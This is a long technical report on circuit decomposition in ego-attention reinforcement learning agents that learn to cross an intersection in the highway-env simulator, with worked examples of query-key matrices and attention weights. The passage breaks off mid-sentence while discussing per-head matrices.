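# Circuit Decomposition in Attention-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents

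## Learned agents, attention and circuits

Circuit decomposition breaks a trained neural network into smaller computations that a person can write down and check. Researchers tried it on image-recognition networks before they turned to language models. A smaller, partly informal literature applies it to reinforcement learning agents that have an attention layer, which gives some things in a scene more weight than others. For example, the network controlling a simulated car at an intersection receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, weighs them, and outputs a decision to slow down, hold speed or accelerate. The decomposition should show which facts about which vehicles produced that decision, and through which of the network's weights.

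### Observation, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and the next observation. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and the calculation of the reward. When a network drives a car, the network is therefore the agent and the car is part of the environment.

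What the agent should maximise is reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The sum of future rewards after step t is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a crash penalty of −5 that arrives as the third reward from now counts as 0.81 × −5, or −4.05.

A policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action or to action probabilities. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

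$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1}, a') \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,\right]$$

The value of braking now equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over what the other drivers might do in between. An agent that has these values does not need to look ahead, because it simply takes the action with the largest value.

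The Bellman equation can't be solved exactly for most interesting problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years of computing. Deep Q-learning therefore trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a) for each action, and moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation, computed from steps the agent has taken. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, making actions more likely when they led to more reward than usual. A network can also be trained without new experience, by learning to predict the actions in recorded play. A decision transformer is trained this way and also takes a target reward as input.

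The choice among these methods determines what the network's outputs mean, and therefore what a circuit can explain. In a Q-network, a component that adds 0.5 to the output for "accelerate" raises that action's predicted future reward by 0.5. In a policy network, the same addition usually raises the action's log-odds by 0.5. A network trained on recordings predicts what the recorded player would do, even when that is a poor choice.

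None of these outputs is reliable everywhere. TD-Gammon plays backgammon with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it may decide badly in a large fraction of all positions, the ones that never come up against experts. Circuits seem to call for the same caution, because a circuit that explains a car's choices in ordinary traffic may not explain them in traffic that was rare in training.

### Attention over vehicles

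A driving network must handle a changing number of nearby vehicles, and its estimates should not depend on the order in which a program lists them. An attention layer meets both requirements. *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019) describes one built for a simulated car that crosses an intersection.

Each vehicle i enters as a short list of numbers for its position, velocity and heading. The network turns that list into a longer vector, the embedding x_i, with the same weights for every vehicle. Index 0 is the ego vehicle, the one the agent controls. Three learned matrices then act on the embeddings:

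- the query, q₀ = W_Q x₀, which the network computes for the ego vehicle only
- a key for every vehicle, k_i = W_K x_i
- a value for every vehicle, v_i = W_V x_i

One can read the query as a description of the sort of vehicle that matters to the ego vehicle just now, and a key as a description of vehicle i in the same terms. The dot product of the two is large when they match. (A "value" in this sense is a vector and has nothing to do with an action value.) The whole operation is scaled dot-product attention:

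$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q_0 \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q_0 \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, so this Q is not the action value either. Each query and key has d_k entries. Dot products spread over a wider range when the vectors have more entries. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product has variance d_k, and dividing it by √d_k brings the variance back to 1. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights α_i, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

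In an invented scene, the ego vehicle waits at an intersection while vehicle A approaches from the left and vehicle B is farther off. If the scaled scores are 0 for the ego vehicle, 2 for A and 1 for B, their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. This gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the output is 0.09 v₀ + 0.67 v_A + 0.24 v_B. Listing B before A doesn't change the output, because each weight still multiplies the same vehicle's value. Since the weights sum to 1, raising one vehicle's score lowers the weights of the others. If B speeds up until its score is also 2, A's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.47, although nothing about A has changed.

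An attention layer usually has several heads, which run this calculation in parallel with separate query, key and value matrices. In Leurent and Mercat's network, a linear layer combines the heads' outputs, and the network adds the result to the ego vehicle's embedding. The ego vehicle's own features therefore also reach the later layers directly, bypassing attention.

Language models use the same formula with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in place of vehicles. Every token has its own query, so each head's attention weights form a table with one row per token. The driving network has only one query per head, and so one row of weights, which makes it much easier to study.

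### Important inputs and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover what a network computes from its weights and internal values. It is usually compared to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. *Mechanistic?* (2024) credits the term to Chris Olah and traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published between 2020 and 2021. The paper also notes that many recent papers use the term for any inspection of a network's internals. That definition is too broad to be of much use for agents.

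In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish mechanistic work, which seeks to explain how a model solves a general class of problems, from an older line of work on why a model made a particular decision. In the procedure they describe, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, going back to an earlier step if it fails. They say bluntly that researchers have often neglected the testing and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

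*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit as the minimal part of a network's computation that is responsible for a given task. Because minimality is hard to establish, this report uses a weaker definition. A circuit is a part of the network's computation with a stated input, output and function. For example, the input might be the distance and speed of a vehicle approaching from the left, the output a change in the action value of accelerating, and the function to lower that value as the gap closes. Researchers can test this description by moving the vehicle and checking whether the action value changes as described.

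A saliency map supports a weaker claim. It is a heatmap of the input regions that most influence the network's output, and it does not show how the network uses them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, showed how easily people read more into such maps. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a hole through the wall lets the ball in behind it. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlighted the area around such a tunnel, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers then mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side. If that explanation were right, the highlighted area should have moved with the tunnel, but the saliency pattern did not persist, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

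That is one agent in one game, but drawing conclusions from saliency maps without testing them was common. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. The review counted maps of attention weights as saliency maps. Nine of the 46 claims used those, and none of the nine had been tested. Atrey and colleagues advise treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, which seems fair.

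Attention weights alone cannot show whether an agent brakes for a vehicle or speeds up because of it. Multiplying a trained attention layer's value matrix W_V by −1 leaves its queries and keys unchanged, so its attention weights stay the same. But each vehicle's contribution to the layer's output changes sign. If the action values are a linear function of that output, a vehicle that used to lower the value of accelerating now raises it.

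### The origin of the two circuits

Attention weights describe only half of what an attention head does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made the division precise for language models. Its central observation is that which tokens a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes and how it writes that information into the output.

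The unscaled score between two embeddings is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. This product is part of the query-key (QK) circuit, which sets the attention weights. Similarly, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, which carries a head's result back into the rest of the network, act only through the product W_O W_V. That product is part of the output-value (OV) circuit, which sets what an attended token adds to the output. Multiplying out a network with a single attention layer gives a sum of one term for the direct path and one for each head.

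Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately, even though the attention weights depend on the input. If one runs the network once, records the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights frozen, the output becomes a linear function of the input tokens. In the traffic scene, the weights stay fixed at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the layer only adds up transformed embeddings in those proportions.

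The split can also lead to mistakes, because a head whose effect factors into "where to attend" and "what to add" cannot represent every three-way combination of tokens. If one head makes a language model more likely to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

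Every attention head has a QK circuit and an OV circuit in this sense, even in an untrained network, because both are products of matrices. Identifying them is therefore routine, but claims about their function are empirical and need evidence.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) successfully explained the circuits that solve a toy problem. They trained 151 small networks, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.9%. Their QK circuits gave more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and their OV circuits copied whichever number received the attention. The direct path contributed almost nothing.

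The researchers then used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Checking every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that relied on the split into paths guaranteed about 95% accuracy with 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Shorter proofs that relied more on the interpretation guaranteed 70% or less, so the account of the circuits is close to what the networks do but incomplete.

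Agents are messier than this, as were the larger models in the original work. Elhage and colleagues limited their study to attention-only language models with at most two layers. They left out the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of ordinary neurons that normally sit between attention layers, and called that omission a major weakness. Sharkey and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether heads are the right units, since a single head can perform several unrelated jobs and one job can be spread over several heads.

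Freezing the attention weights leaves unexplained why a model attends to one word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a language model that completes a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally with the name "Sally". With frozen weights, their analysis found only that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it. They then broke the QK attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. One important key-side feature marked the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. The method explains individual scores but does not directly explain how they compete in the softmax.

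For a driving agent, the question is then which input features drive which action, and by which route. Vehicle A's speed is part of x_A. It can alter A's key, which affects the weight A receives, or A's value, which affects what A contributes at a given weight. The ego vehicle's speed has more routes to the output. It enters the query, where it can shift the weights of all the vehicles at once, it enters the ego vehicle's own key and value, and it reaches the output along the direct path, without attention. Calling A's speed "important" doesn't identify the route. The routes have different effects when vehicle B is also in the scene, because a higher score for A takes weight away from B, while a change in A's value leaves B's contribution to the attention output unchanged.

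## An attention network that learns to cross an intersection

The paths by which vehicle A's speed can affect an action depend on the network's layout. Circuit analyses of driving agents rely on one design, which Leurent and Mercat trained to cross a busy intersection. They trained it in highway-env, a driving simulator that Leurent released in 2018 and the Farama Foundation now maintains. In this task, the agent receives a list of positions and speeds instead of camera images, so the meaning of every input is known before analysis starts.

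### The intersection task

The ego vehicle has to turn left at an intersection where two roads cross at right angles, without traffic lights. Leurent and Mercat trained this policy only on left turns because they have the most conflict points with other traffic and the lowest priority. A low-level controller steers the vehicle. The agent only chooses among SLOWER, NO-OP and FASTER, which amounts to deciding whether to let another vehicle pass or to go first.

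The agent earns a reward of 1 when it drives at maximum velocity, −5 when it collides, and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the episode. Braking earns no reward by itself, so if a trained Q-network gives SLOWER the highest action value, it predicts that the other actions will lead to less reward later.

The task has changed a little since 2019. In the current version (Farama Foundation, *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*), the agent's actions raise or lower its target speed among 0, 4.5 and 9 metres per second. The speed reward rises from 0 at 7 metres per second to 1 at 9, so driving at 4.5 earns no more speed reward than standing still. The code also gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which the paper does not describe, and limits each episode to 13 seconds. Action values from agents trained on different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

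The agent observes up to 15 vehicles, itself included, and seven features of each:

- presence, which is 1 for a real vehicle and 0 for an empty row in the list
- position, x and y
- velocity, v_x and v_y
- the cosine and sine of the heading, which avoid the jump from 359 degrees to 0

The simulator rescales positions from ±100 metres and velocities from ±20 metres per second to a range of −1 to 1. Suppose vehicle A from the three-vehicle example is 30 metres west of the centre and drives east at 8 metres per second, in a lane whose middle is 2 metres south of the centre line. Its features are then (1, −0.30, 0.02, 0.40, 0, 1, 0).

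These coordinates are absolute, so the distance between the ego vehicle and A is not an input. The network could compute it from the two vehicles' coordinates, but it may not need to. Because the ego vehicle always arrives on the same road, A's coordinates alone show how far A is from the place where their paths cross.

All the other vehicles follow fixed rules and start with random positions, speeds and destinations. Each one follows the car ahead according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for controlling speed and distance within a lane. That formula ignores cross traffic, so Leurent and Mercat added a second rule. Each vehicle predicts its neighbours' positions over the next three seconds, assuming constant velocity. If it predicts a collision, the vehicle with the lower road priority brakes until a collision is no longer predicted. In the current code, the horizontal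 road has priority over the vertical one, and the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, a left turn from the vertical road, ranks last.

The reward doesn't include right of way, so the agent can only learn it from which vehicles brake. Leurent and Mercat changed which road had priority, trained a policy under each arrangement and started both from the same state. The policy trained on the non-priority road yielded to incoming vehicles, while the one trained on the priority road acted as though they would give way and drove more aggressively. This is only one illustrated comparison, but it indicates that a trained agent's behaviour, and presumably its circuits, depend on how other vehicles drove during training.

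The Farama Foundation's *Intersection* warns that the simple rule other cars follow to avoid collisions sometimes fails, and that crashed cars then block the ego vehicle's way. It treats this as tolerable because it is rare and the ego vehicle can wait for the episode to end. The maintainers later traced the problem to an oversight. According to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles*, a car before version 1.12 searched for neighbours only on its own lane segment, so it could not detect a vehicle just past the segment boundary, even directly ahead. The intersection-v0 environment keeps this behaviour so that researchers can reproduce old results, and intersection-v2 corrects it. An agent trained on v0 may have learned to allow for collisions between other cars.

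### From features to action values

For a scene with all 15 vehicles, the network performs the following steps:

| Step | Calculation | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | seven features per vehicle | 15 × 7 |
| Encoder | two layers of 64 units, run on each vehicle separately | 15 × 64 |
| Query | from the ego vehicle's embedding only | 32 per head, two heads |
| Keys and values | from every vehicle's embedding | 15 × 32 each, per head |
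| Attention weights | softmax of query-key products divided by √32 | 15 per head |
| Head output | sum of the values, weighted by attention | 32 per head |
| Combination | linear layer on the two head outputs together | 64 |
| Addition | combination plus the ego vehicle's embedding | 64 |
| Decoder | two layers of 64 units and an output layer | 3 action values |

With only the ego vehicle, A and B in the scene, every 15 becomes a 3 and the weights of the network stay the same. The steps from the attention weights to the addition fit into one equation:

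$$h = x_0 + W_O \begin{bmatrix} \sum_i \alpha_i^{(1)} v_i^{(1)} \\[4pt] \sum_i \alpha_i^{(2)} v_i^{(2)} \end{bmatrix}$$

The superscripts number the two heads, and the brackets stack their outputs, 32 numbers each, into one vector of 64. The ego vehicle's embedding x₀ is added unchanged, and this term is the direct path. The decoder takes only h as input and outputs the values of the actions SLOWER, NO-OP and FASTER.

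The decoder therefore receives information about the other vehicles only through two weighted averages, one from each head. If a head gives half its attention to A and half to B, it passes on the average of their values, and the decoder generally cannot recover what each vehicle contributed. A second head helps because it can average the same vehicles in different proportions.

The design also leaves out relations between other vehicles. Only the ego vehicle has a query, so no step compares two other vehicles, A and B, with each other. If B is about to force A to brake, no attention weight can represent that. Leurent and Mercat call the layer "ego-attention" to distinguish it from the self-attention of language models.

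Leurent and Mercat's network very probably had two encoders, one for the ego vehicle and one for all the others, although their paper describes a single encoder with shared weights. Dahra (2025), in *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*, analysed the circuits of a retrained agent of this kind and listed its layers, which include two such encoders. The listed layers add up to 34,243 parameters. Leurent and Mercat report about 34,000 for their own network, whereas a single encoder would bring the total down to about 29,600. With two encoders, the ego vehicle's speed and A's speed pass through different weights before the query is compared with the key, so a circuit calculation has to use the right encoder for each vehicle.

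### Why the order of the vehicles does not matter

Leurent and Mercat require a policy π to be permutation invariant, meaning that it gives the same action probabilities for every reordering τ of the other vehicles.

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_{\tau(1)}, \dots, s_{\tau(N)})$$

Here s₀ holds the features of the ego vehicle, which is always first in the list, and s₁ to s_N hold the features of the other vehicles.

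An ordinary fully connected network violates this. It reads the list as one row of 105 numbers and has separate weights for each position. If A moves from second place to third, its speed is multiplied by different weights and the output changes. The network treats the reordered scene as a new one and cannot reuse what it learned before. Fourteen other vehicles can appear in about 87 billion orders, and the network would have to learn from experience that all of them describe the same scene. The Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as a possible reason why such networks learn mediocre policies in highway-env.

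When A and B trade places in the list, the attention network still multiplies each vehicle's value by the same attention weight as before. The weights don't change because one encoder processes each of the other vehicles separately, and the softmax divides by a sum over all vehicles, which is the same in any order. This is also true of an untrained network.

Instead of using attention, a network can encode each vehicle with shared weights and then take the average or the maximum over vehicles. With ten vehicles, an average gives each one a share of one tenth, however far away it is, whereas attention lets the shares depend on the scene.

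A spatial grid also removes the ordering. It divides the area around the intersection into cells and writes each vehicle's features into the cell where the vehicle is. Leurent and Mercat used a grid of 32 × 32 cells for comparison, each 2 metres by 2 metres. With seven features per cell, the grid has 7,168 input numbers, most of them for empty cells, while the list has 105. The grid also locates vehicles less precisely than the list does.

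### How well the network drives

Leurent and Mercat compared three networks of similar size: a fully connected network that took the list as input (about 30,000 parameters), a convolutional network that took the grid (32,000), and the attention network (34,000). They trained each network by deep Q-learning for 4,000 episodes with the same settings, and repeated the training with 120 random seeds, far more than usual in this literature.

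The fully connected network learned to accelerate for the immediate reward. It drove fast, made little use of its information about other vehicles and crashed often, so its episodes were short. The convolutional network learned to brake at the intersection and crossed only when it was completely clear. Roboticists call this excessive caution the freezing robot problem. The attention network also slowed down at the intersection, but it used gaps in the traffic and crossed before vehicles that were far away or slow. It earned clearly more reward than the other two.

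The paper reports these results as training curves with 95% confidence intervals but gives no table of final scores. With 120 seeds, the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause of the attention network's advantage is less certain, because the paper doesn't compare it with a network without attention that also reads the list and ignores its order.

Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving*, include that missing case. They trained four networks in highway-env with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and a different reward. DeepSet encodes each vehicle with shared weights and pools the results. LFFDS is a variant of DeepSet with a richer encoding of the features. DecisionPerceiver is their own design. On the intersection task, 500 test runs of each gave these averages:

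| Network | Speed (m/s) | Reward | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet | 7.01 | 4.20 | 32.6% |
| LFFDS | 7.14 | 4.33 | 33.2% |
| Ego-attention | 6.88 | 4.55 | 27.4% |
| DecisionPerceiver | 8.24 | 4.24 | 43.2% |

Ego-attention beat DeepSet, but by much less than the 2019 comparison might suggest, so permutation invariance may account for a good part of the original gain. The averages reflect variation across test runs but not across repeated training, so small differences are doubtful. Contreras and colleagues emphasise DecisionPerceiver's higher speed, but the 2019 ego-attention network had the highest reward in all three of their tasks and appears to drive better at an intersection.

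The agent is still a poor driver by any practical standard. Contreras and colleagues measure safety by how many runs end early, and more than a quarter of the agent's runs did. Researchers who look for circuits in such an agent are therefore explaining a driver that often makes mistakes, and some of the structure in its weights may cause them.

DecisionPerceiver departs from the original design by replacing the ego vehicle's query with a small set of learned queries and combining the result with the ego vehicle's state only afterwards. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that this makes attention maps harder to extract.

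Other researchers have applied the attention layer to new tasks and simulators. The thesis code *DRL Self Awareness Safety* trains the two-head version on highway-env's roundabout for 60,000 episodes. *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar layer for left turns, right turns and driving straight on, in the simulators SUMO and CARLA. It adds an input for the intended direction and a safety layer that corrects dangerous actions. Its agent uses attention in the network that chooses the action, but not in the one that estimates action values. An output-value circuit in this agent would therefore describe changes to the chosen action before the safety layer corrects it, and would not directly describe changes to predicted reward.

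Ta, Le and colleagues (2025) departed further from the original in *Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention*. They trained several cars to merge on a highway and let every observed vehicle attend to every other, so their network can compare A with B. The network then concatenates the results into one vector for fully connected layers, which makes the order of the vehicles matter again.

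### What the heads attended to

To inspect the attention weights, Leurent and Mercat drew lines from the ego vehicle to the others, with a colour for each head and a thickness proportional to the weight. One head attended only to vehicles coming from the left, and the other to vehicles in front and on the right. Both gave more weight to vehicles whose position, heading and speed made a collision likely, and little to those that were far away or whose paths did not conflict with the ego vehicle's. The weight on a vehicle tended to rise as it came closer.

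In one complete episode, the left-hand head first attends to a vehicle approaching from the left, then switches to the next one from that side as soon as the first has passed. The other head follows a vehicle in front and, once it has passed, attends to the ego vehicle itself. When the last vehicle has cleared the crossing, the agent's attention is on the ego vehicle and it drives on. Because attention weights must sum to 1, a head can withdraw attention from the other cars only by shifting it to the ego vehicle's own key.

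In the most striking example, the agent has stopped at the intersection and is attending to a vehicle whose destination is still uncertain. When the vehicle's heading changes, showing that it will turn right and stay out of the way, the attention drops and the agent immediately starts to accelerate.

These observations are all qualitative and come from selected frames. Leurent and Mercat do not count how many of the 120 training runs produced the same division between left and right. They also did not switch off a head to see whether the agent would then overlook traffic from one side. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain decisions at all. The turning vehicle's new heading changes both its key and its value. Either change might have made the agent accelerate, and the lines on the screen would look the same in either case.

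## How the query and the keys select a vehicle

If the encoders are linear and have no biases, the network's weights alone determine how each pair of features affects one head's attention scores. The driving network's encoders are nonlinear and have biases, so the result below is exact for a simplified network and approximate for the real one.

### One matrix for every pair of features

Let s₀ be the ego vehicle's features and s_i those of another vehicle, both written as columns. With linear encoders, the embeddings are x₀ = W_ego s₀ and x_i = W_others s_i. The head then computes a query and a key:

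$$q_0 = W_Q W_{ego}\, s_0, \qquad k_i = W_K W_{others}\, s_i$$

The score e_i of vehicle i is their dot product divided by √d_k. Substituting the two expressions gives

$$e_i = \frac{q_0^{\top} k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} = s_0^{\top} M s_i, \qquad M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_{ego}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_{others}$$

M is the head's QK circuit, traced back to the input features. It has one row for each ego feature and one column for each feature of another vehicle. With seven features on each side, it has 49 entries, few enough for a person to read them all. The corresponding matrix for a language model has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues put its size at about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

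Each entry M_ab weights the product of ego feature a and feature b of the other vehicle, and the score is the sum of these weighted products. A positive entry raises the score when the two features have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. In highway-env, positions and velocities range from −1 to 1, so a positive entry can reduce attention to half of the other vehicles.

M is also easier to interpret than the queries and keys themselves because its entries refer to named features. The individual numbers in a query or key have no meaning of their own, since rotating all of a head's queries and keys by the same angle changes these numbers but leaves every dot product the same.

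The ego vehicle's presence feature is always 1, so the presence row of M adds to a vehicle's score whatever the ego vehicle is doing. A head could use this row to attend to eastbound cars at all times. Elhage and colleagues use the same device in their mathematical analysis, where they replace biases with an extra input that always equals one. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model, where some heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is.

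The entries are hard to compare with one another for two reasons. First, their size depends on the units of the inputs. If the simulator divided velocities by 10 metres per second instead of 20, all velocity inputs would double, and entries half as large would produce the same scores. Second, the features overlap. A car driving east has a positive v_x and a heading cosine of 1, so a head can give eastbound cars higher scores through either column or both. Two agents could therefore have visibly different matrices and still attend to nearly the same vehicles.

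### The three-vehicle example

The numbers in this example are invented, and they replace the scores that the first section gave to the same three vehicles. To keep M small, the ego vehicle has only two features, its speed (1.0) and its distance to the junction (0.5). Every other vehicle also has two, closeness and closing speed, where a negative closing speed means that the vehicle is moving away. Vehicle A is close and approaching, with features (0.9, 0.8). Vehicle B is equally close but driving off, with features (0.9, −0.5). The matrix, with the division by √d_k already included, is

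$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The large entry at the lower right links the ego vehicle's distance to the junction with the other vehicle's closing speed. Multiplying the entries by the features gives the scores:

| Ego feature × other vehicle's feature | Entry of M | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed × closeness | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| speed × closing speed | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
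| distance × closeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| distance × closing speed | 4 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Score | | 4.2 | 0.3 |

The ego vehicle's own key also gets a score, which is set to 1.0 in this example. The exponentials of the three scores are 66.7 for A, 1.35 for B and 2.72 for the ego vehicle. Dividing each by their sum gives the attention weights in the first row below. In the second row, A's closing speed has dropped to 0, which lowers its score to 1.8.

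| Scene | A | B | Ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approaches | 0.943 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| A stops approaching | 0.598 | 0.133 | 0.269 |

The fall in A's score alone makes B's weight seven times as large.

### Only differences between scores matter

Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the softmax divides that factor out again. The ratio of two attention weights therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores:

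$$\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B} = \exp(e_A - e_B) = \exp\!\left(s_0^{\top} M (s_A - s_B)\right)$$

A's score is 3.9 higher than B's, so A gets about 49 times B's weight. The same rule explains the factor of 3.4 in the number-comparing networks of Gross and colleagues, where the scaled score rose by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the number.

A term that adds the same amount to two vehicles' scores does not change the difference between them. Closeness adds 1.8 to A's score, more than any other term, but it adds 1.8 to B's as well, so A's lead over B comes entirely from closing speed. Closeness does raise both vehicles' weights relative to the weight on the ego vehicle's own key.

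For the same reason, the size of a score is uninformative by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that QK weights are not comparable between different queries, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. The driving agent has only one query at a time, but the query changes whenever the ego vehicle's speed or position does. A vehicle with a score of 2 may receive nearly all the attention at one step and very little at the next.

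A vehicle's weight also depends on how many other vehicles are present. If twelve more vehicles like B joined the scene, each with a score of 0.3, A's weight would fall from 0.943 to 0.767 even though its own score stayed at 4.2. Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for the effects that keep a head from attending to other positions.

The softmax also makes attention respond unevenly to the features. When A already has 94% of the weight, small changes in its score barely change that weight. The slope of the softmax at that point predicts that removing A's closing speed would lower its weight by 0.13, but the actual drop is 0.345. Elhage and colleagues warn that when a head's attention is highly concentrated, gradient-based attribution methods can give a low rating to the input that drew it. It is safer to change the feature and recompute the weights.

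The difference rule helps with a question that Dahra left open. In the retrained intersection agent, Dahra found strong positive entries between the ego vehicle's y coordinate and the x, y and v_y of other vehicles, and asked whether the network was computing a distance. For positions p₀ and p_i, the negative of the squared distance is

$$-\lVert p_0 - p_i \rVert^2 = -\lVert p_0 \rVert^2 + 2\,p_0 \cdot p_i - \lVert p_i \rVert^2$$

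The first term is the same for every other vehicle, so it cannot affect which of them gets more attention. The second is a sum of products of coordinates, which M can supply. The third requires the squares of the other vehicle's coordinates, which linear embeddings do not contain. A head with linear encoders therefore cannot, in general, rank vehicles by distance. The real encoders are nonlinear and might approximate the missing term, but inspecting the entries of M would not show this.

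### The ego vehicle's own key

The ego vehicle competes for attention too, and its features pass through a different encoder on the way to the key. Its own score therefore needs a second matrix:

$$e_0 = s_0^{\top} M_{self}\, s_0, \qquad M_{self} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_{ego}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_{ego}$$

Leurent and Mercat describe a single shared encoder, which would make W_ego and W_others the same, so one matrix would work for every vehicle. In a network with two encoders, applying M to the ego vehicle gives a score that the network never computes.

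M_self is also read differently because its rows and columns represent the same features. The entries for speed × distance and distance × speed multiply the same product, so only their sum affects the score. A heatmap of M_self can therefore show a strong entry that the matching entry across the diagonal cancels completely.

The ego vehicle's own score works as a threshold that no other vehicle can change. Another vehicle gets more attention than the ego vehicle only if its score is higher. In the example, A passes the threshold of 1.0 and B does not. If A left the scene, the ego vehicle would hold two thirds of the attention and B one third. This fits the final frame of Leurent and Mercat's episode, where the agent attended to itself once the last car had cleared the crossing.

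The threshold also helps explain the strong negative entry that Dahra reports between the ego vehicle's y coordinate and the presence of other vehicles. Presence is 1 for every real vehicle, so this entry adds the same amount to all their scores. It can therefore shift attention between the ego vehicle and the traffic as a whole, but not from one of the other vehicles to another. The shift changes as the ego vehicle moves along its road.

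### How head size limits the matrix

A score depends only on a query and a key, each with d_k numbers. The rank of W_Qᵀ W_K, which is the number of independent comparisons in the score, is therefore at most d_k. In the driving network, the matrix that compares embeddings is 64 × 64 but has a rank of at most 32.

The extreme case is a head whose query and key are single numbers. Its matrix has rank one and splits into two lists of weights, a for the ego vehicle and b for the others:

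$$M = a\,b^{\top}, \qquad e_i = (a \cdot s_0)(b \cdot s_i)$$

Each of the other vehicles then has a fixed rating, b · s_i, and the ego vehicle's state only multiplies all the ratings by the same factor. The state can strengthen, weaken or reverse the preference, but it cannot change which features affect the ratings most.

The example's matrix has rank two, so the relative weights of closeness and closing speed can change with the query. At a distance of 0.5 from the junction, closeness has a weight of 2 and closing speed a weight of 3, so a distant vehicle that approaches fast (0.2, 0.8) outscores a nearby stationary one (0.9, 0) by 2.8 to 1.8. At the junction, with a distance of 0 and the same speed, the weight of closing speed falls to 1, and the stationary vehicle leads by 1.8 to 1.2. A rank-one head could produce this reversal only by also reversing the order of every other pair of vehicles.

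The limit has little practical effect for the intersection agent, because a matrix with seven rows cannot have a rank above seven and each head allows a rank of up to 32. The limit is much tighter in language models, where heads with 64 dimensions compare tens of thousands of tokens.

A trained head may use far fewer components than its limit. The networks of Gross and colleagues also had 32 dimensions, but one component of their QK matrix was about 620 times as strong as the next. Its query side was almost constant, so the preference for larger numbers barely depended on which number the query came from. Kamath and colleagues found at least two components active when a language model continued a sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue". One matched "Mary" with the word after an earlier "Mary", and another matched the names of aunts or uncles with each other. The cross terms were weak.

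The head that attends to traffic from the left in Leurent and Mercat's agent could plausibly be of the first kind. The ego vehicle always arrives on the same road, so "from the left" always means the same coordinates, and the query may add little. One could check this using the singular values of that head's M, which measure the strength of each component.

### Why each head needs its own matrix

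Programs usually store the query weights of all heads in one large matrix and the key weights in another. With two heads, multiplying these full matrices gives

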